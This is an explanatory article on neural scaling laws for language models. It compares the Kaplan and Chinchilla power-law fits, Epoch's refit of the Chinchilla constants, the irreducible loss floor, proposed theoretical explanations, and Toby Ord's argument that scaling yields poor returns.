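# Do larger neural networks hit diminishing returns? Power-law loss scaling and what it buys in capability

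## What is being measured, and what would diminishing returns mean?

A neural scaling law is an empirical relation between the resources used to create a neural network (its size, its training data and the computing power spent on training) and how well the network performs. For language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, this relation is unusually regular. Researchers can train a set of small models, fit a curve to their prediction errors and forecast the error of a much larger model before building it. The curve flattens, so each further improvement takes a larger increase in resources than the one before. People disagree about whether to call this "diminishing returns", partly because they mean different things by the phrase.

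The question matters because artificial networks are free of the biological limits on brain size. A human brain has to fit in a skull that can pass through the birth canal, it runs on roughly 20 watts, and it has nine months to grow before birth. The builders of an artificial network can keep doubling its size as long as they can pay for the chips, electricity and data. That freedom matters much only if larger networks keep becoming more capable. If a network a thousand times larger were barely more capable than its predecessor, progress would have to come from somewhere else.

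### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The network's size is its number of parameters, usually written N. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI paper that shaped most later work on scaling, used a collection of web pages containing 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. Its models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. GPT-3, which OpenAI released the same year, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens.

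The first and largest phase of training is pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this across the whole corpus. The result is a base model, which developers then shape for particular uses by further training or careful prompting. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says that pretraining creates the abilities and the later techniques elicit them.

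Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that all this takes. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it simply. Running the model forward over one token costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so that

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where D is the number of training tokens. For GPT-3 this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Such numbers mean little by themselves. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* offers a comparison for 10²⁷ operations, the amount that GPT-5 would have needed had it kept to the growth of earlier GPT models: a million repeats of GPT-2's training run, or an ordinary laptop running for 30 million years.

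Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so the same budget can train a large network on little data or a smaller one on more. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a practitioner's essay, compares parameters to a telescope's aperture and data to its exposure time. Increasing either reveals fainter detail, but both draw on the same limited compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) tested this trade-off using the compute that had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The same compute trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. A claim about the returns to "larger" models therefore needs to specify whether it concerns parameters alone or the whole compute budget.

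### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining reduces a model's cross-entropy loss, usually just called the loss. If the model gives a probability of 0.25 to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is ln(1/0.25), or about 1.39 nats (the unit is named for the natural logarithm). The loss would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and zero at a probability of 1. Researchers report the average loss over many tokens of text that the model did not see in training. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary used by Kaplan and colleagues would have a loss of about 10.8, which is roughly where training begins.

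Perplexity is the exponential of the loss (Chang, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, university lecture slides), so it carries the same information. A loss of 1.39 corresponds to a perplexity of 4, which means that on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity, the term Pachocki prefers, is another name for the loss.

Two loss figures are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises this objection in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He adds that the measure covers only pretraining, which he thinks leaves out at least half the picture. Pachocki concedes much of this himself. Letting a model reason at length before it answers improves its abilities drastically without changing its perplexity, and predicting the next token is not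 a task people care about. Loss is still worth tracking because it is precise, sensitive and hard to game. A model can lower it only by predicting the text better.

### The floor and the excess

Loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary text. After "She poured herself a glass of", the writer might have put water, wine or milk, and even a perfect predictor could not be sure which. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) splits expected loss into the entropy of the text plus an excess. The entropy comes from writers' freedom to choose the next word, and it sets a floor called the irreducible loss. The excess comes from the model's shortcomings, and only this part can shrink with scale.

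The height of the floor depends on the text and on how much context the predictor has. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, good models often predict difficult mathematics and code more easily than a random person's blog, because a proof follows its own logic while a blogger changes the subject and mentions friends by name. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) divides the floor into a part that richer context can remove and a subjective part that it cannot. Adding parameters and data changes neither part.

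Hoffmann and colleagues build the floor into their formula for loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated E at 1.69 nats from the losses of its training runs. Putting Chinchilla's own size and token count into the fitted formula gives a loss of about 1.94, so by this estimate roughly 0.25 of the model's loss came from its finite size and training data, and the rest from the unpredictability of the text.

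The distinction changes how large an improvement looks. Suppose a successor lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.89. That is a reduction of under 3% in the whole loss but 20% in the excess, the part that was left to learn. The second figure depends on the estimate of the floor. If the floor were really 1.5, the same improvement would remove about 11% of the excess.

Nobody can observe the floor directly. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* notes that the loss on a given word does not reveal how much of it is entropy and how much is excess, and that separating them requires asking humans. In practice, researchers fit a curve and see where it seems to level off. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) did this for images, where the curves visibly bent towards a constant, but they could get no meaningful estimate for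 language even with data from the largest models of the time. Hoffmann and colleagues' value of 1.69 is a fitted constant for one data mixture and one way of splitting it into tokens, and in 2026 Pachocki still listed the floor among the unknowns.

A model whose loss is close to its floor can still gain ability as it grows. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to generate images and trained them further to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the loss on generating images had nearly stopped falling. They suggested that the last small fraction of the loss can hold a good deal of meaning. The result may not carry over to language, but it shows that ability can keep improving after the loss has nearly flattened.

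### Linear, logarithmic and power-law relations

A power law has the form y = a·x^(−p), so every doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor. When the exponent p is small, big increases in x change y only a little. The table compares a power law with p = 0.3 to a linear and a logarithmic relation as x grows tenfold at each step.

| Input x | Linear, y = x | Logarithmic, y = 1 + log₁₀ x | Power law, y = x^(−0.3) |
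|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 0.06 |

In the linear column each extra unit of input adds the same amount. In the logarithmic column each tenfold increase does, and the total can rise without limit. The power law falls, as loss does, and here each tenfold increase halves what is left. The remaining amount never reaches zero, but the drops get smaller and smaller: 0.50, then 0.25, then about 0.13. (The exponents that researchers have measured for total loss are a good deal smaller than 0.3.)

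With a small exponent, a power law is hard to tell apart from a straight line against the logarithm of size over a modest range. At p = 0.05, two tenfold increases in size take y from 1.00 to 0.89 to 0.79, which is almost the same drop each time, and Chang asks in the slides which of the two should describe the data. Over a large enough range they diverge, because the straight line would eventually take the loss below zero, which is impossible, while the power law flattens.

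Researchers usually plot scaling laws with both axes logarithmic, which makes a power law a straight line and can obscure its flattening. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, complains in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that the famous plots of Kaplan and colleagues seem at first to show error falling steadily with no diminishing returns, even though the relation they depict can involve diminishing returns.

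### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

**Less gain per added parameter.** In the economist's ordinary sense of diminishing returns, the next unit of input yields less than the last one did. It is not disputed that scaling laws have this property for loss. In the power-law column above, going from 1 to 10 takes 9 units of input and lowers y by 0.50, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 units and lowers it by 0.06, so the gain per unit drops by a factor of about 8,000. Loss has a floor, so equal gains could not continue forever.

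Diminishing returns can mean that each doubling of scale brings a smaller gain. This sense is closer to how developers plan, since they scale by multiples. Under a power law, each doubling reduces the loss by a smaller amount but by the same ratio, so whether returns diminish depends on which measure one uses. If ability rose logarithmically with compute, each doubling would add the same amount, although choosing a scale on which to measure ability is a separate problem.

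The meaning of diminishing returns also depends on what is being doubled. Kaplan and colleagues use the phrase narrowly, for the case where either the network or the data grows while the other stays fixed. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* derives a stricter version, in which the scarcer resource sets the loss and adding more of the other brings no benefit at all. Hoffmann and colleagues advise growing both in equal proportion, so doubling the parameters also means doubling the tokens, which quadruples the compute. The financial cost depends on more than the scaling law. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, argues that the compute in a scaling law is an abstraction, "logical compute", and that the practical burden depends on the efficiency of the physical computing as well as on the exponent. As the curve flattens, whether further scaling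 remains affordable depends on how fast computing gets cheaper.

In a very short note, *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who has followed scaling closely, argues that when people in the field say "diminishing returns", they really mean results worse than the known power law predicts. Returns were always diminishing under that law, so it would be news only if a large model had a higher loss than the law forecast.

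Gwern had made the same point in November 2024, in a comment on an Econlib post. The post, *the importance of diminishing returns* (2024), discussed a Bloomberg report that progress on language models had slowed. It said that development was in a lull "if Bloomberg is correct" and allowed that methods other than ever larger datasets might get around the problem. Gwern replied that the severe diminishing returns were well known, that researchers had measured them extensively, and that developers were already using the power laws to forecast and design their models.

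Gwern's sense is the most useful of the three for judging news about AI, because it can turn out false. It is harder to apply than it looks, though, since a single run that misses its forecast may only have gone badly. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* lists what has to work at once for loss to keep falling on schedule: the training objective, the data, the architecture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the engineering. A fault in any of them would look to outsiders as if the scaling law no longer held. The essay, which its author presents as a practitioner's impressions more than settled science, adds that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss of models that train on one fixed mixture of data. Developers now also use "scaling" to mean better data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which have no comparably firm forecasts against which to judge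 a disappointing model.

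## How fast does loss fall as a network grows?

Developers judge a new model against forecasts that come from a line of experiments begun in 2017. These experiments consistently found that loss falls as a power law, but their results differ on how steep the law is and on how to divide a compute budget between a bigger network and more text. The second difference has had larger consequences for the industry.

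### What each study varied

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu varied the amount of training data in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took random slices of a dataset, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the network size that gave the lowest error on each slice. They did this for language modelling, machine translation, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing).

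Error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in all four areas, but the exponents differed widely. They were about 0.31 for image classification error, 0.30 for speech, 0.094 for language models that predicted the next character, and 0.066 for those that predicted the next word. With an exponent of 0.066, doubling the data lowered the loss by only about 4.5%. Statistical theory had led researchers to expect exponents of 0.5 or 1. For example, the error in estimating a coin's bias from repeated flips falls with an exponent of 0.5.

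The steepness of the curve hardly depended on the network's design. Three different designs of recurrent network, a type common in language modelling before transformers, gave almost the same exponent when predicting words. When predicting characters, a better optimiser lowered the whole curve by about 5% without making it steeper. Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent. Ord makes a similar observation about later algorithmic progress in Forethought's essay, as part of his case that returns are poor.

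The Baidu team also used the power law to catch training mistakes. When their word models began to fall behind it at 10% of the corpus, they suspected the training settings rather than the law. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

Kaplan and colleagues varied the size of transformers directly, along with the amount of data and the length of training. They first checked that parameter count is a sensible measure of size. Networks with the same number of parameters reached nearly the same loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

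They reported an exponent of 0.076 for parameters when data is plentiful, 0.095 for data when the network is large, and 0.050 for compute when the developer splits it in the best way. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. Their curve for parameters is

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

which has no floor in it. At 88 trillion parameters it gives a loss of exactly 1 nat, and beyond that it keeps falling towards zero. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the real curve would have to flatten at some point, but they saw no sign of it in their range.

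Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They trained models of each size on several amounts of data, so size and data varied independently. Their exponents are 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. These look several times steeper than Kaplan's because they describe only the excess loss.

### Why the advice on size changed

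For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the network about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. The industry had followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, Gopher, Jurassic-1 (178 billion parameters) and Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) all trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer, which is between half a token and two tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla.

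Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower the learning rate on a planned schedule, and the loss is lowest when the schedule ends with the run. Kaplan's team used one schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and took the loss of shorter runs from partway through it. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was higher than in a run planned to stop there, and short training looked worse than it is. The distortion would have been greatest at small compute budgets, where most runs that fit the budget are short, and would have made small networks with long training look best there. It faded at large budgets, so the best network size appeared to grow faster with compute than it does.

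*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that Kaplan's team extrapolated from the early part of training, before the models had converged, and so favoured larger models trained for fewer steps.

The sizes of the test networks also affected the results. Many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of Hoffmann's had more than 500 million. The curve of best loss against compute bends slightly, so projections from very small networks come out differently. The two teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding table, which converts each token in the vocabulary into a list of numbers, because the curves came out cleaner without it, while Hoffmann and colleagues included it. The table is a small share of a large network's parameters, but one of Kaplan's smallest networks, with two layers and a width of 128, had about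 0.4 million parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule for choosing network size against Kaplan's at 10²¹ operations. Kaplan's rule gave 4.68 billion parameters and theirs gave 2.86 billion. They trained one network close to each size, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

*Agentic Large Language Models* points out that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, but that a developer who expects to run a model billions of times may prefer a small one with far more training, because it costs less to use. The parameter count of a commercial model is therefore weak evidence of whether larger networks would have had a lower loss.

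### The Chinchilla formula with numbers in it

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, is the sum of a floor E, a term that shrinks with network size N, and a term that shrinks with the amount of training data D. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

For Chinchilla, N is 70 billion and D is 1.4 trillion. N^0.34 is about 4,870, so the parameter term is 406.4 / 4,870, or about 0.083. D^0.28 is about 2,520, which makes the data term 0.163. The two terms add up to Chinchilla's excess loss of about 0.25. The table shows what the formula gives for larger versions of the same run.

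| Change to Chinchilla's run | Compute | Size term | Data term | Excess loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 10× parameters | 10× | 0.038 | 0.163 | 0.201 | 1.891 |
| 10× tokens | 10× | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.169 | 1.859 |
| 10× both | 100× | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.124 | 1.814 |

A hundred times the compute lowers the total loss by about 6% and halves the excess. Using ten times the parameters on the same text lowers the total by about 2% and the excess by 18%. This second gain is small because a larger network shrinks only the size term, and the data term is already bigger. Even an infinitely large network trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens as Chinchilla would have a loss only 4% lower. Training Chinchilla on ten times the tokens, without enlarging it, would lower the loss by nearly as much.

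The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, the larger network trained on less text, which is about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's. On WikiText-103, a test set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher had a perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16, a difference in loss of 0.08 nats. The agreement is only rough because the formula describes a different mixture of text and because, as Hoffmann and colleagues warn, Chinchilla may have seen some of the test text in training.

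Chinchilla's exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 and Kaplan's 0.050 predict similar improvements near the top of Kaplan's range. For a network with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 2.58, of which 0.89 is excess. Doubling the compute, split evenly between size and data, lowers the total loss by 3.4% under either Kaplan's exponent or the Chinchilla formula. The match is partly luck, since the two teams used different text and different tokens. At Chinchilla's own size, most of the loss is floor, and doubling the compute lowers the total by only 1.3%. Over the hundredfold increase in the table, Kaplan's law predicts a fall of 21%, compared with 6% from the Chinchilla formula. A pure power law in total loss fits well while the excess is large, but predicts too much improvement as the loss approaches the floor.

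### How firm the numbers are

The Chinchilla figures are extrapolations. The largest network in the fit had about 16 billion parameters and the longest run used about 500 billion tokens, so Chinchilla lies outside the fitted range and the hundredfold version lies far outside it. Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs at large scale, Chinchilla and Gopher, and none at intermediate scales.

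The constants have a more specific problem, which emerged when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to reproduce the fit without the original data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the training runs from a published scatter plot. They read each point's position and converted its colour into a loss, accurate to about 0.01. They then excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240 runs.

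Epoch's constants fitted the points much better than the published ones. Most of the gap came from rounding. Hoffmann's data exponent was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The rest of the gap came from a mistake in the fitting procedure, and was still large enough to change the best split of compute at Chinchilla's scale. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so the program stopped before it found the best values. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed this. The same mistake made the published uncertainty too narrow. Epoch estimated that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

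The next table compares the two sets of constants. The three rows on loss come from putting each set into the formula.

| | Published fit | Epoch's refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Excess loss at Chinchilla's size | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fall in total loss, 10× both | 6% | 4% |
| Fall in excess loss, 10× both | 50% | 56% |
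| Best number of tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The refit mostly supports Hoffmann's practical advice. At the best split of a compute budget, a 1% increase in parameters should lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens, so α times the size term should equal β times the data term. At Chinchilla's size, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046 for these products, which implies that Chinchilla should have been trained on much more text. With the refit, both are 0.028. Hoffmann's team had also estimated the best split in two ways that did not use the formula, and both gave about 20 tokens per parameter, as the refit does.

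The split between floor and excess loss is much less secure. Epoch puts the floor at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03, so the published value of 1.69 is about four standard errors away. Raising the floor to 1.82 removes more than a third of Chinchilla's estimated remaining excess loss. It also makes the data term about equal to the size term, whereas the published fit had the data term twice as large. The gain from ten times the parameters alone happens to be about 2% with either floor. In the discussion of the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, one commenter uses a distinction from physics to argue that the floor and the coefficients A and B are "non universal" details, while the exponents reveal more about the model, the training and the problem. Of the two exponents, only the one for size has held up well.

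The more popular of Hoffmann's alternative methods trains networks of several sizes with the same compute, fits a parabola to their losses, and takes the size at its lowest point as the best. Open Athena's web page *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* attributes some of the method's appeal to its simplicity, since it needs no optimiser of the kind that stopped early in Hoffmann's fit. However, the real loss curve is not a parabola. In the paper of the same name, Xu, Elmatad and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial losses with no noise, so that any error had to come from the method, and it still gave the wrong best size. When they applied their results to the published data for Llama 3, Meta's open model, they found that the method allots too few parameters. The misallocation is equivalent to 6.5% of a training budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations,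 roughly four times the number used to train Chinchilla.

The formula is also hard to fit to finished models. If every model has 20 tokens per parameter, size and data rise together, and because the two exponents are close, the two terms have nearly the same shape. Many combinations of constants then fit equally well. Separating the two terms takes deliberately unbalanced runs, which would waste money for any other purpose. Other people's fits are hard to check too. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, 45 of which used a power law, and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

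Forecasts of total loss are more reliable than this suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was highly accurate. This is OpenAI's own account, and a company has little reason to publish a failed forecast, but the result fits the arithmetic above. Hoffmann's and Epoch's constants give values for Chinchilla's excess loss that differ by more than a third, but their values for its total loss differ by only 2%. A developer who scales size and data together along a planned path can predict total loss without knowing how much of it is floor.

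### When text runs short

Growing the network and the data together takes a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a network of a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one of 10 trillion on about 216 trillion. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again, but their formula does not cover this case because they fitted it to runs that made less than one full pass over the data. Chinchilla itself trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times and on its main collection of web pages 1.24 times.

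Muennighoff, Rush and Barak (2025) used 400 training runs to measure how repeating training text affects loss. For a fixed compute budget, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss as an equal amount of new text. With more repetition, the value of extra compute decayed, eventually to zero. In the worked example, four passes over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the data term from 0.163 to about 0.11, and lowering it much further would be hard without new text. Beyond that point, a larger network shrinks only the size term, and the returns to size diminish much faster than the balanced law implies.

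Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that parameters and tokens should still grow roughly in proportion, but with fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better. Muennighoff and colleagues explored ways to cope with a shortage of training text, such as adding computer code or dropping some of the usual filters.

### Why a power law?

No theory predicted the exponents before the experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues note that simple mathematical models suggest exponents of about 0.5 for both network size and data, but the values they fitted to their experiments are lower. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2020, and they disagree about whether the law comes from the data, the network or both.

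One explanation for the power law starts from the geometry of the data. Text or images may have many thousands of measurable features, but most combinations never occur, and the ones that do may lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions, d. Suppose a network approximates the right answer by covering this surface with N patches and fitting a flat piece to each. The width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). The error of a flat piece grows with the square of its width, and the squared error with the fourth power, so the excess loss falls as N^(−4/d). On a line, where d is 1, doubling the number of patches cuts the squared error sixteenfold. With 12 dimensions, doubling the number makes each patch only 6% narrower and cuts the squared error by about a fifth. Sharma and Kaplan made this argument in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, and Bahri, Dyer and colleagues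 developed it further in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

The theory explains why exponents differ between kinds of data but change little between network designs, as Hestness and colleagues had found. It is hard to test on language because the implied dimension depends on which exponent we use. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies about 12 dimensions, while Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53. Much of the difference comes from whether the fitted curve includes a floor on the loss.

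*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, by Yizhou Liu of MIT, looks instead at how a network stores what it has learned. A language model has to represent many more features (concepts, words, grammatical roles) than its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token. A model of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so the features have to overlap, a condition called superposition, and they interfere with one another. For random directions the average squared overlap is 1/m, and Liu finds that one part of the loss falls in proportion to 1/m. Another part comes from the network's layers, which in Liu's account work mainly by averaging out each other's errors.

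Converting width into parameters lets us compare the inverse-width law with the measured exponents. Kaplan counts about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters in a standard transformer. If depth grows in proportion to width, the parameter count N grows as the cube of the width, so a loss inversely proportional to width falls as N^(−1/3). In a sample of Hoffmann's test networks, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, width grew 5.6 times while size grew 93 times, which gives an exponent of 0.38. The fitted values were 0.34 and 0.35. The agreement is encouraging, but the inverse-width law covers only part of the loss, while the fitted exponents describe the whole size term.

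A third explanation is based on how unevenly words are used. A few words make up much of any text, while a long tail of others appears rarely. Under this pattern, known as Zipf's law, a word's frequency is a power law of its rank. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it. They represented each token by a fixed random list of numbers and limited the list's length, or width, so the model's excess loss came only from lack of capacity, not from imperfect training. They derived this excess exactly from the width, the vocabulary size and the steepness of the word frequencies. Under certain conditions it follows the familiar scaling laws, and the derived curves closely matched experiments on real text from WikiText2 and OpenWebText. The quantization model, in which a network learns separate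 skills in order of how often they are useful, also starts from a long-tailed distribution.

Enoch and Dohmatob suggest that the long tail of language may explain how loss scales with training as well as with capacity. If so, a larger network keeps improving because there is always something rarer to learn, but each new item lowers the average loss by less because it comes up less often. But their evidence comes from a model that uses one token of context, and a transformer uses thousands.

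## Does the power law itself show poor returns?

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (January 2025), Toby Ord argues that the power law itself shows poor returns. He accepts the measurements of Kaplan and colleagues but thinks people have misread them. In his view, the smooth curves that persuaded AI companies to build ever larger models show how badly those models turn extra resources into accuracy. The mathematics is not in dispute. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that power laws mean diminishing returns with increasing scale, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) interprets them the same way. Ord goes further by quantifying how severe the diminishing returns are, and his figure depends heavily on which loss he measures.

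### Compute as the 20th power of accuracy

Ord starts from the exponent of 0.050 for compute. A lower loss is better, which makes the exponent negative and awkward to think about, so he defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, 1/L. Halving the loss doubles the accuracy. Accuracy then grows as the 20th root of compute, which is slower than taking a square root four times over. Turned round, the relation is

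C = k × a²⁰,

where a is accuracy and k is a constant. Raising accuracy by 10% takes 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 times, the compute. Doubling it takes 2²⁰, or about a million times. Ord finds the same factor on Kaplan's chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises a millionfold. By the same conversion, doubling accuracy would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters or 1,500 times the data, if the other resource were plentiful.

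For a standard of comparison Ord turns to computer science, which roughly counts a problem as tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size and intractable if they grow exponentially. He notes that the powers in practice are rarely above 3, so few computer scientists would call a problem with a power of 20 tractable. (He thinks benchmark scores such as those of OpenAI's o1 model look worse still, because they need exponentially more compute for equal gains.)

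Ord also considers the GPT models, where each generation used about 70 times the compute of the last: about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2, 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Each was perceptibly better, but Ord remarks that in any other area of life we would expect that much from 70 times the resources. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by 19%. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites losses of 5.16 for a large version of GPT-2 and 4.36 for GPT-3, a fall of about 16%. These losses are not in nats per token, but only their ratio matters here. Ord's exponent therefore describes the fall in total loss over that range fairly well.

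### Halving the total or halving the excess

The millionfold figure comes from very small models. The larger of Ord's two points on the chart used about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, some 36,000 times fewer than GPT-3. By the same law, another millionfold increase would take the loss from 3 to 1.5, but Kaplan and colleagues expected the law to fail before that. They found that their equations for compute and data contradicted each other at large scale, because the data in their recommended runs grew too slowly to support the loss that the compute law predicted. The two predictions cross at roughly three times GPT-3's compute, at a loss of about 1.7 nats. They called these values highly uncertain, with the compute uncertain by as much as a factor of ten. They also conjectured that 1.7 might roughly estimate the entropy of language. It is close to the floor of 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues later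 fitted to different text.

With a floor that high, Ord's question has no answer for a large model, because no amount of compute could halve its loss. Chinchilla's estimated loss is 1.94, and half of that, 0.97, is below the floor. Halving the excess above the floor is possible but takes about a hundred times the compute, as the worked example in the previous section showed. The table compares the estimates, with the last column calculated from the exponent, since halving takes 2^(1/exponent) times the compute.

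| What to halve | Constants | Exponent for compute | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss | Kaplan | 0.050 | about 1,000,000× |
| Total loss, starting from Chinchilla | Hoffmann | none, because of the floor | impossible |
| Excess loss | Hoffmann | 0.15 | about 100× |
| Excess loss | Gundlach | 0.155 | about 90× |
| Excess loss | Epoch's refit | 0.18 | about 50× |

Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse. He points out that the curve of loss against compute in Hoffmann and colleagues' chart is not straight on logarithmic axes, and concludes that the compute needed for a given accuracy grows faster than any fixed power. That is correct for total loss, but a floor under the loss produces this kind of bend. Near a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, total loss in the Chinchilla formula falls as the 0.052 power of compute, so compute rises as about the 19th power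 of Ord's measure of accuracy, close to his figure of 20. At Chinchilla's own size, total loss falls as the 0.019 power of compute, and compute rises as about the 52nd power of accuracy. The exponent for the excess loss above the floor is 0.15 at both sizes, so the apparent worsening comes from the floor making up a larger share of total loss.

Hoffmann's team noticed the bend too and left it for future work. The floor is only an estimate, so some of the bend could still reflect a real loss of efficiency at scale.

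Kaplan's team suggested that the excess, a model's distance from the noise floor, would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might represent a significant gain in quality. Their reason was that adding random tokens to the test text would raise every model's loss by the same amount, because no model can predict them, without making any model worse. But it would change Ord's accuracy. For example, a successor to Chinchilla with 70 times the compute and a loss of 1.82, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94, has 6% higher accuracy. If random tokens add 2 nats to both losses, that advantage shrinks to 3%, while the successor's excess is still 47% lower.

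Much of Ord's case still holds after the correction. With an exponent of 0.15, the compute required grows as the reciprocal of the excess loss raised to a power between six and seven, more than double the power of 3 that he treats as the practical limit. Doubling the compute removes about 10% of the excess. Starting from Chinchilla, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 nats, and a second hundredfold increase lowers it by only 0.06. If the exponents for size and data had been 0.5, as simple theory suggests, halving the excess would take 16 times the compute instead of 100. The returns are poor by these standards, though halving the excess takes only a ten-thousandth of the compute in Ord's headline figure. Neither figure measures how much ability a given fall in loss brings.

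### The price of moving along the curve

One reply to Ord is that the price of computing and the amount needed to reach a given loss together fall fast enough to make up for a flat curve. Gundlach and colleagues assume that each year hardware delivers 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as effective. A fixed budget's effective compute then grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year. At that rate, a developer on a fixed budget gets a hundredfold increase, and so halves its excess loss, in a little under three and a half years.

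Ord anticipated part of this. He cites estimates that the compute in large training runs was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. But he objects that algorithmic progress only shrinks the constant in front of the scaling law. A computer scientist would not be impressed by an exponential-time algorithm whose constant keeps shrinking, because the exponential soon outgrows the savings.

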